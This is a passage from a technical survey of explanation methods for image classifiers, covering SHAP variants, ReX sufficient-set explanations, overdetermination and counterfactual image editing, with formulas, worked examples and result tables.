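LIME follows much the same procedure, which *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) breaks down into segmentation, perturbation and a weighted regression on the strings of ones and zeros. The main differences are the weights and the limit on segments. LIME weights a masked image by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. An image with nearly everything masked therefore gets little weight, whereas Kernel SHAP weights it as heavily as one with nearly everything visible. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit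 the explanation to K segments, ten in their main image example. They choose the segments with lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then refit the model to those segments alone. These choices favour a short explanation that is accurate near the original image, but the amounts no longer have to add up to the score. For example, an unweighted fit to all eight rows of the cat table also gives 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20. LIME would approach this fit with a very large σ and no limit on segments. But the fit's constant is 0.135 instead of 0.02, so it predicts 0.795 for the whole image instead of the actual 0.68.

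### Partition SHAP and the Owen formula

Kernel SHAP works with segments drawn in advance. If one segment covers both the dog's nose and part of the sofa, the explanation cannot separate their contributions. Partition SHAP, another method in the SHAP software, starts with the whole image and divides it into smaller and smaller regions.

The method needs a tree in which each region of the image splits into two smaller ones, down to single pixels. It first divides the score between the two halves of the image, as if they were the only two players. Each half gets the average of what it adds with the other half hidden and with the other half visible. The method then divides each half's amount between its own two parts, always hiding or showing the other half as a block. The *Exact explainer* notebook in SHAP's documentation describes the results as Owen values, which apply the Shapley value recursively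 to nested groups. A contributor on GitHub argues that with several levels of nesting the correct name is the Winter value, though the calculation is the same.

Rashid and colleagues write the recursion out in full. Let T be a region, and let Q be the set of pixels outside T that are currently visible. If T splits into T₁ and T₂, and pixel i lies in T₁, then

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁).

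If the method doesn't split T any further, every pixel in T gets an equal share of what T adds:

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = [ v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) ] / |T|.

Treating other regions as blocks reduces the number of queries, but the attributions can then depend on the tree. For the cat image, every possible tree gives the same amounts as the Shapley formula. Suppose instead that the score is 1 when any of the three segments is visible and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are then 1/3 each. If the tree puts A and B in one group and C in the other, each group gets 0.5, so A and B get 0.25 each and C gets 0.5, even though the score depends on all three in the same way. The SHAP documentation presents this as an advantage when the features in a group are closely correlated, since the group gets the credit it would have had as a single feature. With images, this is an advantage only if the tree groups pixels that belong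 together.

The number of queries grows roughly fourfold with each new level of splits. Splitting a region in a given setting takes two new queries, one for each part, and creates four smaller problems, because each part has to be examined with the other hidden and with the other visible. A full tree therefore takes 2 queries for one level, 10 for two, 42 for three and 170 for four. Five levels give 32 regions and take 682 queries, while the exact Shapley formula requires more than four billion selections for 32 separate segments. Going down to every pixel of a 224 by 224 image would take on the order of 50,176², or 2.5 billion, queries.

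Partition SHAP uses a limited number of queries, repeatedly splitting the region with the largest total attribution and leaving less important regions whole. For images, it normally cuts each rectangle in half across its longer side, regardless of what the picture shows. A bird's neck may run diagonally through several rectangles that also contain the water behind it. Separating the neck from the water takes many more cuts, and each level of cuts requires more queries than the last. The queries may run out while the important regions are still rectangles containing both bird and water.

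### Regions that follow the picture

ShapBPT, the method that Rashid and colleagues propose, keeps the Owen formula and the query budget but replaces the rectangles with a binary partition tree, a structure first developed for describing images at several scales. It builds the tree from the bottom up. At first, every pixel is its own region. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

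dist(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) = clr² · area · √perimeter,

until one region covers the whole image. All three factors describe the region that the merger would create. The factor clr² takes the difference between the highest and lowest value in each colour channel, squares it, and adds up the results. Two neighbouring pixels of identical colour have a distance of zero and so merge at once. Doubling the colour range multiplies the distance by four, while doubling the area only doubles it and doubling the perimeter multiplies it by about 1.4. The rule therefore tends to put off mergers across a sharp colour edge until late in the process, which places them near the top of the tree, where the first splits happen. The area factor keeps the tree from becoming lopsided, and the perimeter factor discourages ragged shapes.

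Building the tree uses only the colours and positions of the pixels, so it takes no queries to the classifier. ShapBPT then splits regions, starting with the whole image. It always splits the region with the largest total amount, using two queries per split, until the budget runs out. An early split might separate a pink bird from blue water, a boundary that rectangles could only approximate after many cuts. Unlike segments drawn in advance, these regions can be refined based on the classifier's scores.

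Rashid and colleagues tested factors in the merging rule on 100 photographs, with a budget of 100 queries, by comparing the resulting regions with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Removing the colour factor reduced the best overlap with the outline by 24.4 percent, while removing the perimeter factor reduced it by only 3.8 percent. They did not remove the area factor because that would have unbalanced the trees.

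They then compared ShapBPT with Partition SHAP and LIME, giving each method 100, 500 or 1,000 queries. They evaluated each method by how well its ranked pixels matched the object's outline, and by how the classifier's score changed as they revealed or hid the top pixels.

| Model explained | Images | How ShapBPT compared |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a convolutional network | 574 photographs | at or near the top on every measure, but Partition SHAP did slightly better when revealing pixels |
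| Ideal linear model | the same 574 | ahead of Partition SHAP at every budget |
| SwinViT, a vision transformer | 621 photographs | best on every measure |
| ViT-Base16, a vision transformer | 593 photographs | clearly ahead of Partition SHAP |
| Yolo11s, an object detector | 274 photographs | ahead of Partition SHAP on most measures |
| VAE-GAN, a defect detector | 280 photographs of hazelnuts | clearly ahead of Partition SHAP and LIME |

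The linear model is the most informative of these tests. Its score is the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct amounts are known in advance. SHAP's documentation notes that Owen values equal Shapley values for a linear model, whatever tree is used. With enough queries, Partition SHAP and ShapBPT would therefore give the same answer, and ShapBPT's lead must come from reaching it with fewer queries. When Rashid and colleagues varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 queries, Partition SHAP needed a much larger budget than ShapBPT to achieve similar results.

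The other comparisons are harder to interpret. Regions that follow colour edges, as ShapBPT's do, often match an object's outline even if the classifier relied on the background, so scoring agreement with the outline somewhat favours ShapBPT. Rashid and colleagues also put LIME at a disadvantage by giving it one segment for every five queries. With 1,000 queries, it had to estimate amounts for 200 segments, and a coarser division would have allowed many more queries per segment.

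A tree can also be based on something other than colour. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that both rectangles and SLIC, a common superpixel method, lack consistency properties that a hierarchy of regions should have. It proposes a segmentation meant to keep the meaning of regions aligned from one level to the next, and reports more accurate attributions and shorter running times than other versions of SHAP.

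### Segments from Segment Anything

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) divides the image with Segment Anything, a model trained to outline the objects and parts in any picture, because a reader may find "the dog's head" more useful than a patch of brown pixels. It treats each outlined region as a player and estimates the region's Shapley value from a random sample of selections of regions.

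Sun and colleagues drew 50,000 samples throughout their experiments, which would be slow with a large classifier, so they train a small substitute for each image. A simple linear network takes a string of ones and zeros showing which regions are visible and converts it into input features for the classifier's last layer, which is copied into the substitute and kept fixed. The classifier only has to score enough masked images to train the substitute, which then scores the rest with little computation. LIME also fits a simple model to masked images, but Sun and colleagues argue that reusing the last layer makes theirs more accurate. The method requires access to that layer, so it isn't fully model-agnostic. The Shapley values also describe the substitute, which may behave differently from the classifier on combinations of visible regions it was not trained on.

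The final explanation is the set of regions with the highest total Shapley value. Taken literally, this definition includes every region with a positive value, since each one raises the total. Showing only these regions makes the picture easier to read but omits the evidence against the class.

Hasić (2025), in *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, describes two faster successors. Any Segment Explanation drops the substitute and queries the classifier directly. It scores each region by adding what the region contributes when it is the only one visible to what the image loses when it is the only one hidden:

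[ v({i}) − v(∅) ] + [ v(N) − v(N \ {i}) ].

These are the first and last changes in the Shapley formula, and the method skips the ones in between. It took an average of 1.568 seconds per image, compared with 60.039 seconds for Explain Any Concept. For the cat image, half of each segment's score equals its Shapley value. But in the example where any one of three segments is enough for a class score of 1, half of each segment's score is 0.5, so the halves add up to 1.5 rather than 1. The method can still rank regions, but its scores do not divide up the class score.

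Hasić's other method, CorrSHAP, saves queries by considering only combinations of segments whose pixels are correlated. Its fastest version took 0.40 to 0.78 seconds per image across four networks and two ways of drawing segments, compared with 7 to 36 seconds for ordinary sampling. On tests that reveal or hide the top segments, its results were within two percentage points of ordinary sampling's. The method assumes that segments that look alike are the ones whose effects depend on each other. That seems reasonable for two ears, but an ear and a tail could be just as redundant for a classifier despite looking different.

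Segment Anything and ShapBPT cannot yet be combined directly. Rashid and colleagues explain that the regions Segment Anything outlines may overlap and do not form a tree, whereas the Owen formula needs regions that split in two without overlap. Explain Any Concept is therefore limited to its original regions, even if the classifier relied on a detail inside one of them.

### Explaining the difference between two classes

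SHAP normally explains one class score at a time, so it can give fur a large amount for both "chihuahua" and "French bulldog", the same weakness as in the chihuahua heat maps. To find out what favoured one class over the other, one can apply SHAP to the difference between the two scores,

u(S) = v₁(S) − v₂(S),

where v₁ is the masked score for the predicted class and v₂ the masked score for the alternative. By linearity, each segment's amount for u is its amount for the first class minus its amount for the second. The amounts add up to u(N) − u(∅), and they need no extra queries, since the classifier returns the scores for all classes together.

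Suppose the fur contributes 0.15 to "chihuahua" and 0.14 to "French bulldog", while the nose contributes 0.08 to "chihuahua" and −0.05 to "French bulldog". The fur ranks first in an explanation of the "chihuahua" score alone. In an explanation of the difference between the two scores, the fur gets 0.01 and the nose 0.13, so the nose ranks first. With only two classes, explaining the difference adds no information, because the "not cat" score is always 1 minus the "cat" score. It only doubles each segment's contribution to "cat", giving 0.46, 0.46 and 0.40.

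Subtracting one class's explanation from another's only works if both used the same masked images. Partition SHAP and ShapBPT split regions according to the scores they are explaining, so separate runs for two classes can produce different regions. It is safer to run them on the difference between the two class scores. The logarithm of the ratio between two softmax scores depends only on the two classes' logits, whereas the plain difference between the scores can shrink because a third class has gained, so the two scales can rank regions differently.

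Lundberg and Lee tried this kind of contrast on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They used each method's attributions to choose which 20 percent of the pixels to mask to turn an 8 into a 3, and measured the change in log odds between the two digits over 20 random images. Methods that came closer to the Shapley values produced larger changes. But a large change in log odds does not show how often the classifier's prediction changed to 3.

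## Regions that are enough to keep the class

SEDC's explanation of the cat image is C, but C alone scores only 0.22, so it does not show which segments together are enough for the classifier to output "cat". The SHAP amounts do not show this either. Some researchers hold that an explanation should show a region that keeps the class when everything else is masked. The main proponents are Hana Chockler, David Kelly, Daniel Kroening and Youcheng Sun, who developed the ReX program. They build on Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which defines what it means for one particular event to have caused another.

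### Causes in a masked image

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object that existing methods have no shared definition of an explanation by which to compare them. LIME fits a substitute model, while other programs draw heat maps. Anyone can test whether a region is sufficient by masking the rest of the image and checking that the classifier still gives the same label. The region also shows what information the classifier can use, even if a person would not find it intuitive. In one photograph of a ladybug, ReX found a sufficient region that covered less than 1 percent of the image.

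In Halpern's theory, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. The event and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the event must change the outcome, possibly while some other facts are held as they were. No smaller part of the event may meet the second condition. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), by Chockler and Halpern, applies these conditions to classifiers. Each pixel is either visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the classifier still predicts the original class. Masking one pixel doesn't change the others, so no other facts need to be held fixed.

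The cause then depends on the starting image. If we start from the whole image, the cause is a set of pixels that, when masked, makes the classifier stop predicting the class. This is an evidence counterfactual. Chockler and colleagues instead use as their explanation the cause found from a fully masked image, which is a set of pixels that restores the class when uncovered.

### Sufficient sets and complete explanations

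With c(S) again standing for the class predicted when only the segments in S are visible, S is a sufficient set if

c(S) = c(N).

It is minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, add a stricter notion. A complete explanation is a set S that keeps the class when shown alone and changes it when masked,

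c(S) = c(N) and c(N \ S) ≠ c(N),

while no proper subset of S does both.

The cat image has two minimal sufficient sets, A with C and B with C, which both score 0.68. Both are also complete, since masking either pair leaves a single segment with a score of 0.48. Masking C alone changes the class, but C is not sufficient. Kelly and Chockler call such a set a "necessary explanation". The name can mislead, because A and B together also qualify, even though masking only one of them does not change the class.

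A complete explanation can be much larger than a minimal sufficient set. In the earlier example where any one of three segments gives a score of 1, each segment is sufficient by itself. But the class changes only when all three are masked, so the only complete explanation is the whole image.

Under both definitions, if the fully masked image already receives the original class, the empty set is sufficient but explains nothing. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes a related weakness with scans classified as healthy, where there is no tumour for a sufficient region to locate. It therefore uses ReX's explanations of diseased scans to build counterfactual images of healthy ones.

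### How sufficient sets determine the counterfactuals

Suppose that revealing a segment never loses the class, so that any set containing a sufficient set is itself sufficient. A classifier that behaves this way is called monotonic. Now mask some set E:

- If E shares no segment with one of the sufficient sets, that set stays fully visible and the class stays the same.
- If E shares at least one segment with every sufficient set, the visible remainder cannot be sufficient, and the class changes.

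Masking E therefore changes the class exactly when E contains at least one segment from every sufficient set. The irreducible counterfactuals are the minimal sets that do this, called minimal hitting sets. In the cat image, E must contain a segment from both {A, C} and {B, C}. The minimal sets that do so are {C} and {A, B}, the two evidence counterfactuals found earlier. The sufficient sets can be recovered from the counterfactuals in the same way, since the minimal sets that contain a segment from both {C} and {A, B} are {A, C} and {B, C}.

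For a monotonic classifier, then, a full list of either kind of explanation determines the other. A single item from one list does not. A reader who knows only that A and C are sufficient cannot tell whether masking A would change the class. (It would not, because B and C are also sufficient.)

### When showing more loses the class

Image classifiers are not monotonic, so showing more of an image can change the label. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels in a ladybug photograph that a network labelled "ladybug" when shown alone. With a few more pixels visible (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 20), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. The network labelled the whole photograph "ladybug".

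The hitting-set rule fails here. Masking everything except the sufficient pixels and the few extra ones changes the class to "eft", so some evidence counterfactual must lie entirely within the masked part and share no pixel with the sufficient set. The two explanations would mark separate parts of the photograph, and both would be correct by their own definitions.

The rule does hold under a stricter definition, in which a sufficient set must keep the class whichever other segments are also visible. Kelly and Chockler prove that, for any classifier, such a set shares at least one segment with every class-changing set. The rest of the duality follows, because a set fails the stricter test exactly when masking one or more segments outside it changes the class. The test is difficult to run because it needs so many queries. Testing five segments of a 37-segment photograph would mean scoring every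 selection of the other 32, which is more than four billion images.

Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic use an even stronger definition, in which the other features may take any values. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved the duality for this definition. According to *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023), the duality follows from an older result in model-based diagnosis and is instrumental in listing both kinds of explanation. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a small example in which features 2 and 3 together are the only minimal sufficient set, so freeing either one can change the prediction. The duality also implies that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal class-changing set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. The two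 kinds of explanation therefore identify the same features as relevant but group them differently.

Chockler and colleagues considered requiring that the chosen pixels keep the class whatever the rest of the image contains, but they rejected this because it gives much less intuitive results for photographs. Instead, they test the pixels with the rest of the image replaced by one fixed fill. This makes ReX explanations small and quick to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same when more of the picture is visible.

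### How ReX finds a small set of pixels

Even with one fill, checking that a set is minimal is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. ReX therefore settles for a set that is certainly sufficient and probably close to minimal:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask the rectangles in different combinations and record which combinations keep the class. This takes about 14 queries.
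3. Give each rectangle a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles that have to be masked, without losing the class, before masking this one changes it. A rectangle that never makes the difference gets zero.
4. Choose a combination that keeps the class, cut its rectangles into four again, and repeat. If the class needs two rectangles together, keep one visible while refining the other, then swap them.
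5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility. Spread each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels.
6. Repeat all this from 20 random starting cuts and average the results.
7. Start from a fully masked image and reveal pixels, from the most responsible down, until the original class returns.

For the three segments of the cat image, step 3 gives C a responsibility of 1 because masking C alone changes the class. A and B each get 1/2 because masking either one changes the class only after the other has been masked. The last step reveals C first, which is not enough to keep the class, and then adds A or B, which is enough. It therefore returns one of the two minimal sufficient sets, {A, C} or {B, C}.

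Chockler and colleagues present these values as approximations of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the segment. By that definition all three segments get 1/2, because both sets have two members. With this tie, the last step could reveal A and B before C and return the whole image. The algorithm's rule works better here than the definition it approximates, because its values reflect that C has no substitute.

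ReX refines only the promising rectangles, so it assumes that responsible pixels lie in responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues say that this assumption can fail in principle, especially for adversarial images, but that they do not see it fail in practice. The responsibility map also depends on the number of random starting cuts. For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, one starting cut gave a crude map. Ten gave separate peaks on either side of the person, and after 100 the strongest peak was around the rear tyre. That tyre alone was enough for the class "bus", but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

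### How much of the image is enough

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods on four collections of images. Three were standard: ImageNet, Pascal VOC and ECSSD, a set of complex scenes with hand-drawn outlines. They made the fourth by placing black patches on ImageNet photographs where the patches did not change the class. For every method, they revealed pixels in the order of its ranking until the class returned. These are the average shares of the image needed on the ImageNet photographs:

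| Method | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

Grad-CAM computes importance from a late layer of the network, RISE masks random parts of the image, and GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from the classifier's gradients. ReX needed the fewest pixels to keep the class with all three networks, and it also needed the fewest on the other collections. Chockler and colleagues report an average of 3 to 5 percent of the image, which holds for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but with ViT, a vision transformer, the averages ranged from 14 to 22 percent. ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including the final extraction.

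Chockler and colleagues take the Kernel SHAP result as a sign that the method is not a natural fit for images, but their own figures suggest that it may have had far too few queries for the number of features. They also measured the average class score while revealing the pixels in ranked order, and again while hiding them in that order, as a fraction of the original score. A good ranking makes the first figure high and the second low. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, ReX got 1.11 and 0.34, but Kernel SHAP got 0.25 and 0.26. A random ordering of pixels would also produce two nearly equal figures. Because they ran every method with its default settings, the comparison is weak evidence about how Kernel SHAP would perform with a few dozen segments and enough samples.

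In the test with black patches on ResNet50, 97 percent of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 89 percent for LIME and 85 percent for Grad-CAM. But Kernel SHAP, whose ranking was nearly random, got 92 percent, so chance could account for most of ReX's 97 percent.

ReX did not always lead on the remaining measures. Its pixels fell inside the object's outline about twice as often as LIME's on Pascal VOC with ResNet50, but slightly less often on ECSSD. With ViT, LIME's ranking raised the class score faster than ReX's on all four collections. ReX is clearly ahead on explanation size, which its last step is designed to reduce.

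### Keeping the score as well as the class

A tiny sufficient set may keep the class with a very low score. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "washbasin" with a score of 0.6. The sufficient pixels that ReX found kept that label with a score of 0.04, which can still be the highest of the thousand class scores. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require a minimum score, set as a fraction δ of the original.

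The search for a complete explanation goes down ReX's ranking of pixels and builds two images at each step. One shows only the pixels reached so far, and the other masks those pixels in the original. The search stops when the classifier gives the first image the original class with a high enough score and gives the second a different class. For the washbasin, the pixels found this way scored 0.757, more than the whole photograph, so some of the remaining pixels must have lowered the score. Yet when the pixels needed to bring the score back down to 0.6 were shown alone, the classifier also labelled them "washbasin".

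The class of the second image helps answer a contrastive question that a sufficient set leaves open, namely why the classifier chose one class rather than another. Without its complete explanation, the washbasin became a "toilet seat" and the ladybug a "leaf beetle". A colobus monkey became a guenon, another monkey, when the search masked an area around its muzzle. The classifier evidently needed the muzzle to identify the kind of monkey, but not to recognise it as a monkey. Other results are harder to interpret. For example, one photograph that MobileNet had wrongly labelled "ox" became a "moped".

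Kelly and Chockler ran the search on ImageNet, Pascal VOC and ECSSD with ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin, another vision transformer. The sufficient sets averaged about 4 percent of the image, but matching the original score as well took about 53 percent. With rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM, matching the score took a similar share, 54 and 59 percent, although LIME's sufficient sets were more than three times as large as ReX's. A small part of the image can thus be enough to keep the label even when the score depends on about half of it, so an explanation of the label may not account for most of the score that SHAP divides among the regions.

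### Several regions that each suffice

A photograph may contain more than one region that is enough to keep the class. Chockler and colleagues extracted four different explanations from one photograph of a starfish, each from a different peak of responsibility. Philosophers call this overdetermination, as when two vandals' rocks hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. A reader who sees only one of the four regions might wrongly conclude that covering it would change the label.

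*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* presents a method, CLEAR Image, that looks for such cases. For a chest X-ray that the classifier labels "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), a generative model first draws a healthy version of the same X-ray. CLEAR Image divides both pictures into the same segments, then replaces one to four segments of the original with their healthy counterparts, in every combination, and records the classifier's score for each. It fits a logistic regression to these scores:

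p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ), with w = b + Σ kᵢsᵢ.

Here p is the predicted score for "pleural effusion", and sᵢ is 1 if segment i comes from the original and 0 if it comes from the healthy version. A score above 0.99 requires w to exceed 4.6. In one X-ray, the constant b was −4.9, so the healthy version scored about 0.01. Segment 9 had a coefficient of 11.7, so w was 6.8 when only that segment came from the original. Segment 11 also passed the threshold by itself, so the X-ray counted as overdetermined.

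The paper argues that LIME and Kernel SHAP cannot identify these cases because they model the class score as a sum of segment contributions. If each of two segments has to contribute about 0.99 on its own, the sum predicts almost 2 when both are present, but no class score can exceed 1. The argument is right about the sum, but masked images can still reveal the redundancy if each segment is scored alone, which takes one query per segment.

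CLEAR Image found overdetermination in 17 percent of the 95 test X-rays, or about 16. This figure depends on extrapolation, because the regression is fitted to images with at most four segments replaced but is used to predict the classifier's score when all segments but one are replaced. The paper's error check doesn't test this extrapolation, since it compares the regression with the classifier on counterfactuals, which replace only a few segments. Running the classifier on each supposedly sufficient segment with the others replaced would have shown whether that segment is enough to keep the class.

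The default test also requires a single segment to be enough, so it would miss the cat image, where either A or B is enough, but only together with C. The paper's artificial test images have the same structure. An image counts as diseased if it contains a square and either a triangle or a thin-lined ellipse. For one of these images, the regression correctly showed that the square was needed and that either of the other two shapes was enough alongside it.

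Overdetermination makes counterfactuals larger. If a classifier is monotonic and two separate segments are each sufficient, every counterfactual has to include both. In the X-rays, replacing one segment was enough to change the class in only 17 percent of cases. Another 78 percent needed two to four segments, and the remaining 5 percent had no counterfactual of up to four segments. Overdetermination may not explain all of the larger counterfactuals, since a class can also depend on many weak pieces of evidence.

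Mellone, Di Nardo and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling AI Decisions*, apply the idea of a sufficient region to SEDC-T in a variant that keeps one segment and removes all the others. They tested their approach on 2,054 images of marine litter and a reduced collection of bird photographs. They report that combining SEDC-T with SCOUTER, a classifier with a built-in attention mechanism, gave shorter running times and more detailed explanations than SEDC-T alone. This result is for the combination, not the keep-one variant. Testing each segment alone takes only one query per segment, but it cannot find a sufficient region when the class depends on two segments together, as "cat" does on A and C. A classifier may also fail to recognise an object shown alone, as happened with Vermeire and Martens's computer mouse.

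## Changing the class by adding or replacing image content

Masking only removes content, but a classifier may assign a class because something is missing from the image. If it labels a brain scan healthy, hiding parts of the scan cannot show what would have to be present for the label to be diseased. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, by David Kelly, Tom Yaacov and colleagues, gives an example in which a classifier labels a scan "no tumor" when it does contain one. A clinician who can see the tumour will want to know what would have made the classifier report it. Masking might change the label if a grey patch happened to resemble a tumour, but that would reveal more about the patch than about the scan. SHAP with a fixed fill has the same limitation, because it cannot assign a share of the score to a tumour that isn't in the image.

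Erasing strokes from a handwritten 8 can turn it into a 3, but turning a 3 into an 8 requires adding strokes. Vermeire and Martens describe an earlier method, by Dhurandhar and colleagues, that also looks for pixels that must be absent for the class to hold, and tests them by adding white to the black background. It is much less obvious what to add to a colour photograph, and Vermeire and Martens, writing in 2020, knew of no one who had applied the idea to colour photographs in practice.

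Adding content can also make it too easy to change the class. Pasting a zebra into a photograph of a kitchen or a street would probably change the label to "zebra". Both explanations would be correct, but they would reveal almost nothing about why the classifier had answered "kitchen" or "street". An evidence counterfactual avoids this problem because all its segments come from the image it explains. Methods that add content need some other restriction on where the new content comes from or how much of the image it may replace.

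### Copying parts from an image of the target class

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, took the new content from a real photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class. They call this photograph the distractor. Their method works inside the network, whose earlier layers turn an image into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one area of the picture. The later layers turn the grid into class scores. If F(x) is the grid of the original image and F(x′) is the grid of the distractor, the edited grid is

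F* = (1 − a) ∘ F(x) + a ∘ P F(x′).

Here P rearranges the distractor's cells, so any cell can go to any position. The vector a has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The aim is to replace as few cells as possible while making the later layers predict the target class. The network stays fixed.

Finding the true minimum would take too long, so Goyal and colleagues use a greedy search much like SEDC. It tries every pair of one original cell and one distractor cell, makes the replacement that most raises the logarithm of the target class's score, and repeats until the target class scores higher than the original class. With a 7 by 7 grid, the first round tries 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs, though each trial runs only the network's later layers. A faster version uses gradient-based optimisation instead. On bird photographs, it found the same solution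 as the greedy search in about 80 percent of cases.

In the first example, the classifier labels a bird "crested auklet", and the explanation should show why it did not choose "red-faced cormorant". An importance map might mark the crown, neck and beak, even though the two species share many of these features. The search instead picks out the beak in both photographs. The reader sees both photographs with the beaks outlined, but not an auklet with a cormorant's beak, because the copying happens in the grid and produces no picture.

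Vermeire and Martens object that the method needs images of the target class, which an outside user may not have. It also needs access to the network's layers. Nothing in the search requires the two cells to show the same thing, so it can replace a wing with a beak, or a patch of sky with a foot. *SCOUT* (2020), which describes a rival method, reports that Goyal and colleagues' search sometimes selects irrelevant background. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, therefore required the exchanged regions to contain the same part of the animal, and used several distractor images at once to make a suitable match easier to find.

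A matched pair of cells can still fall on the background instead of the animal, because patches of grass look alike. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, address this by outlining the animal in each photograph with Segment Anything and excluding every cell outside the outline. They rank the original image's remaining cells by importance for its class and keep only the highest. They then discard pairs whose contents differ too much and try the rest until the predicted class changes. The search maximises the target class's score plus a smaller term that rewards similarity between the exchanged cells.

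The following results are for ResNet-50 on bird photographs and count all edits made until the class changes. The bird dataset has labelled points for body parts such as the beak.

| Method | Both cells contain a labelled part | Both cells contain the same part | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 50.9% | 6.8% | 3.5 |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 60.3% | 30.2% | 3.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61.9% | 29.1% | 3.0 |

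Most of the improvement came in 2022, with the similarity filter that Zhang and colleagues reused. When they tested their two filters separately, this one raised the share of same-part exchanges from 22.1 to 30.2 percent. Selecting cells by importance hardly affected that share, but it reduced the average number of edits from 3.4 to 2.9. Even the best of these methods exchanges the same body part in less than a third of cases on this network.

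Keeping edits on the animal makes them easier to understand, but it can hide what the classifier does. If a network tells two seabirds apart by the water behind them, the correct explanation is a background cell, and a method that excludes background will select some less important feature of the bird. This would improve the score on Zhang and colleagues' measures, which reward edits on body parts.

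### Painting new content inside a fixed region

Copying cells doesn't produce a picture of the result, but generative models can. Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images through many small steps, and use the classifier to steer those steps towards the target class. However, a diffusion model may alter the entire picture. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had changed until the classifier labelled it "bulbul". The method had modified the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered.

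Their own method, RCSB, can only change pixels inside a region R chosen beforehand. It looks for an image x′ that meets two conditions:

1. The classifier assigns x′ to the target class.
2. x′ is identical to the original everywhere outside R.

An inpainting model, trained to fill gaps in photographs, generates the content of R. Each step moves the filling towards a realistic image and a higher log score for the target class. The parameters of both networks stay fixed. A first version worked badly because the half-finished filling was full of noise, unlike the classifier's training images. Sobieski and colleagues therefore gave the classifier the inpainting model's current estimate of the finished image. They also smoothed and rescaled the classifier's influence, and started from a partly noised copy of the original content instead of an empty region.

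They measured realism with FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. In a trial with about 2,000 images of zebras and sorrel horses, these changes reduced FID from 46.4 to 16.1.

The region can come from an importance map, a program that outlines a named object, or a user with a brush tool. With importance maps and a region of about 10 percent of the image, RCSB changed the class to the target in 94.7 percent of cases for zebras and sorrels, and in all cases for cheetahs and cougars and for two breeds of cat. Its FID ranged from 8.0 to 23.0, compared with 33.1 to 46.9 for the best earlier method. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that keeping most of the original pixels may skew such comparisons, since the result resembles the originals however good the new part is.

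Because everything outside the region stays the same, the change inside it must have caused the new label, as Sobieski and colleagues rightly say. This is an advantage over unconstrained editing, but it does not show that the original label depended on that region. They also tried freeform regions covering 10 to 20 percent of the image, matched to the images at random, and changed the class in 88 to 97 percent of cases. In one photograph of a cat, painting tiger colours on either the paws or the snout was enough to produce the label "tiger". An edit therefore shows that the new content is enough to produce the new label, given the rest of the image, and many regions may have room for such content. It does not show which feature within the region caused the change, since colour, texture and shape may all have changed together.

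The region can also come from the edit itself. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers and then reconstructs it. The method has two stages:

1. Adjust the compressed image towards the target class for at most 25 steps. Add up the gradients from these steps to find where the classifier responds most, then blur and threshold the result to make a soft mask.
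2. Edit the compressed image again, this time only under the mask, until the classifier predicts the target or the method reaches 500 steps.

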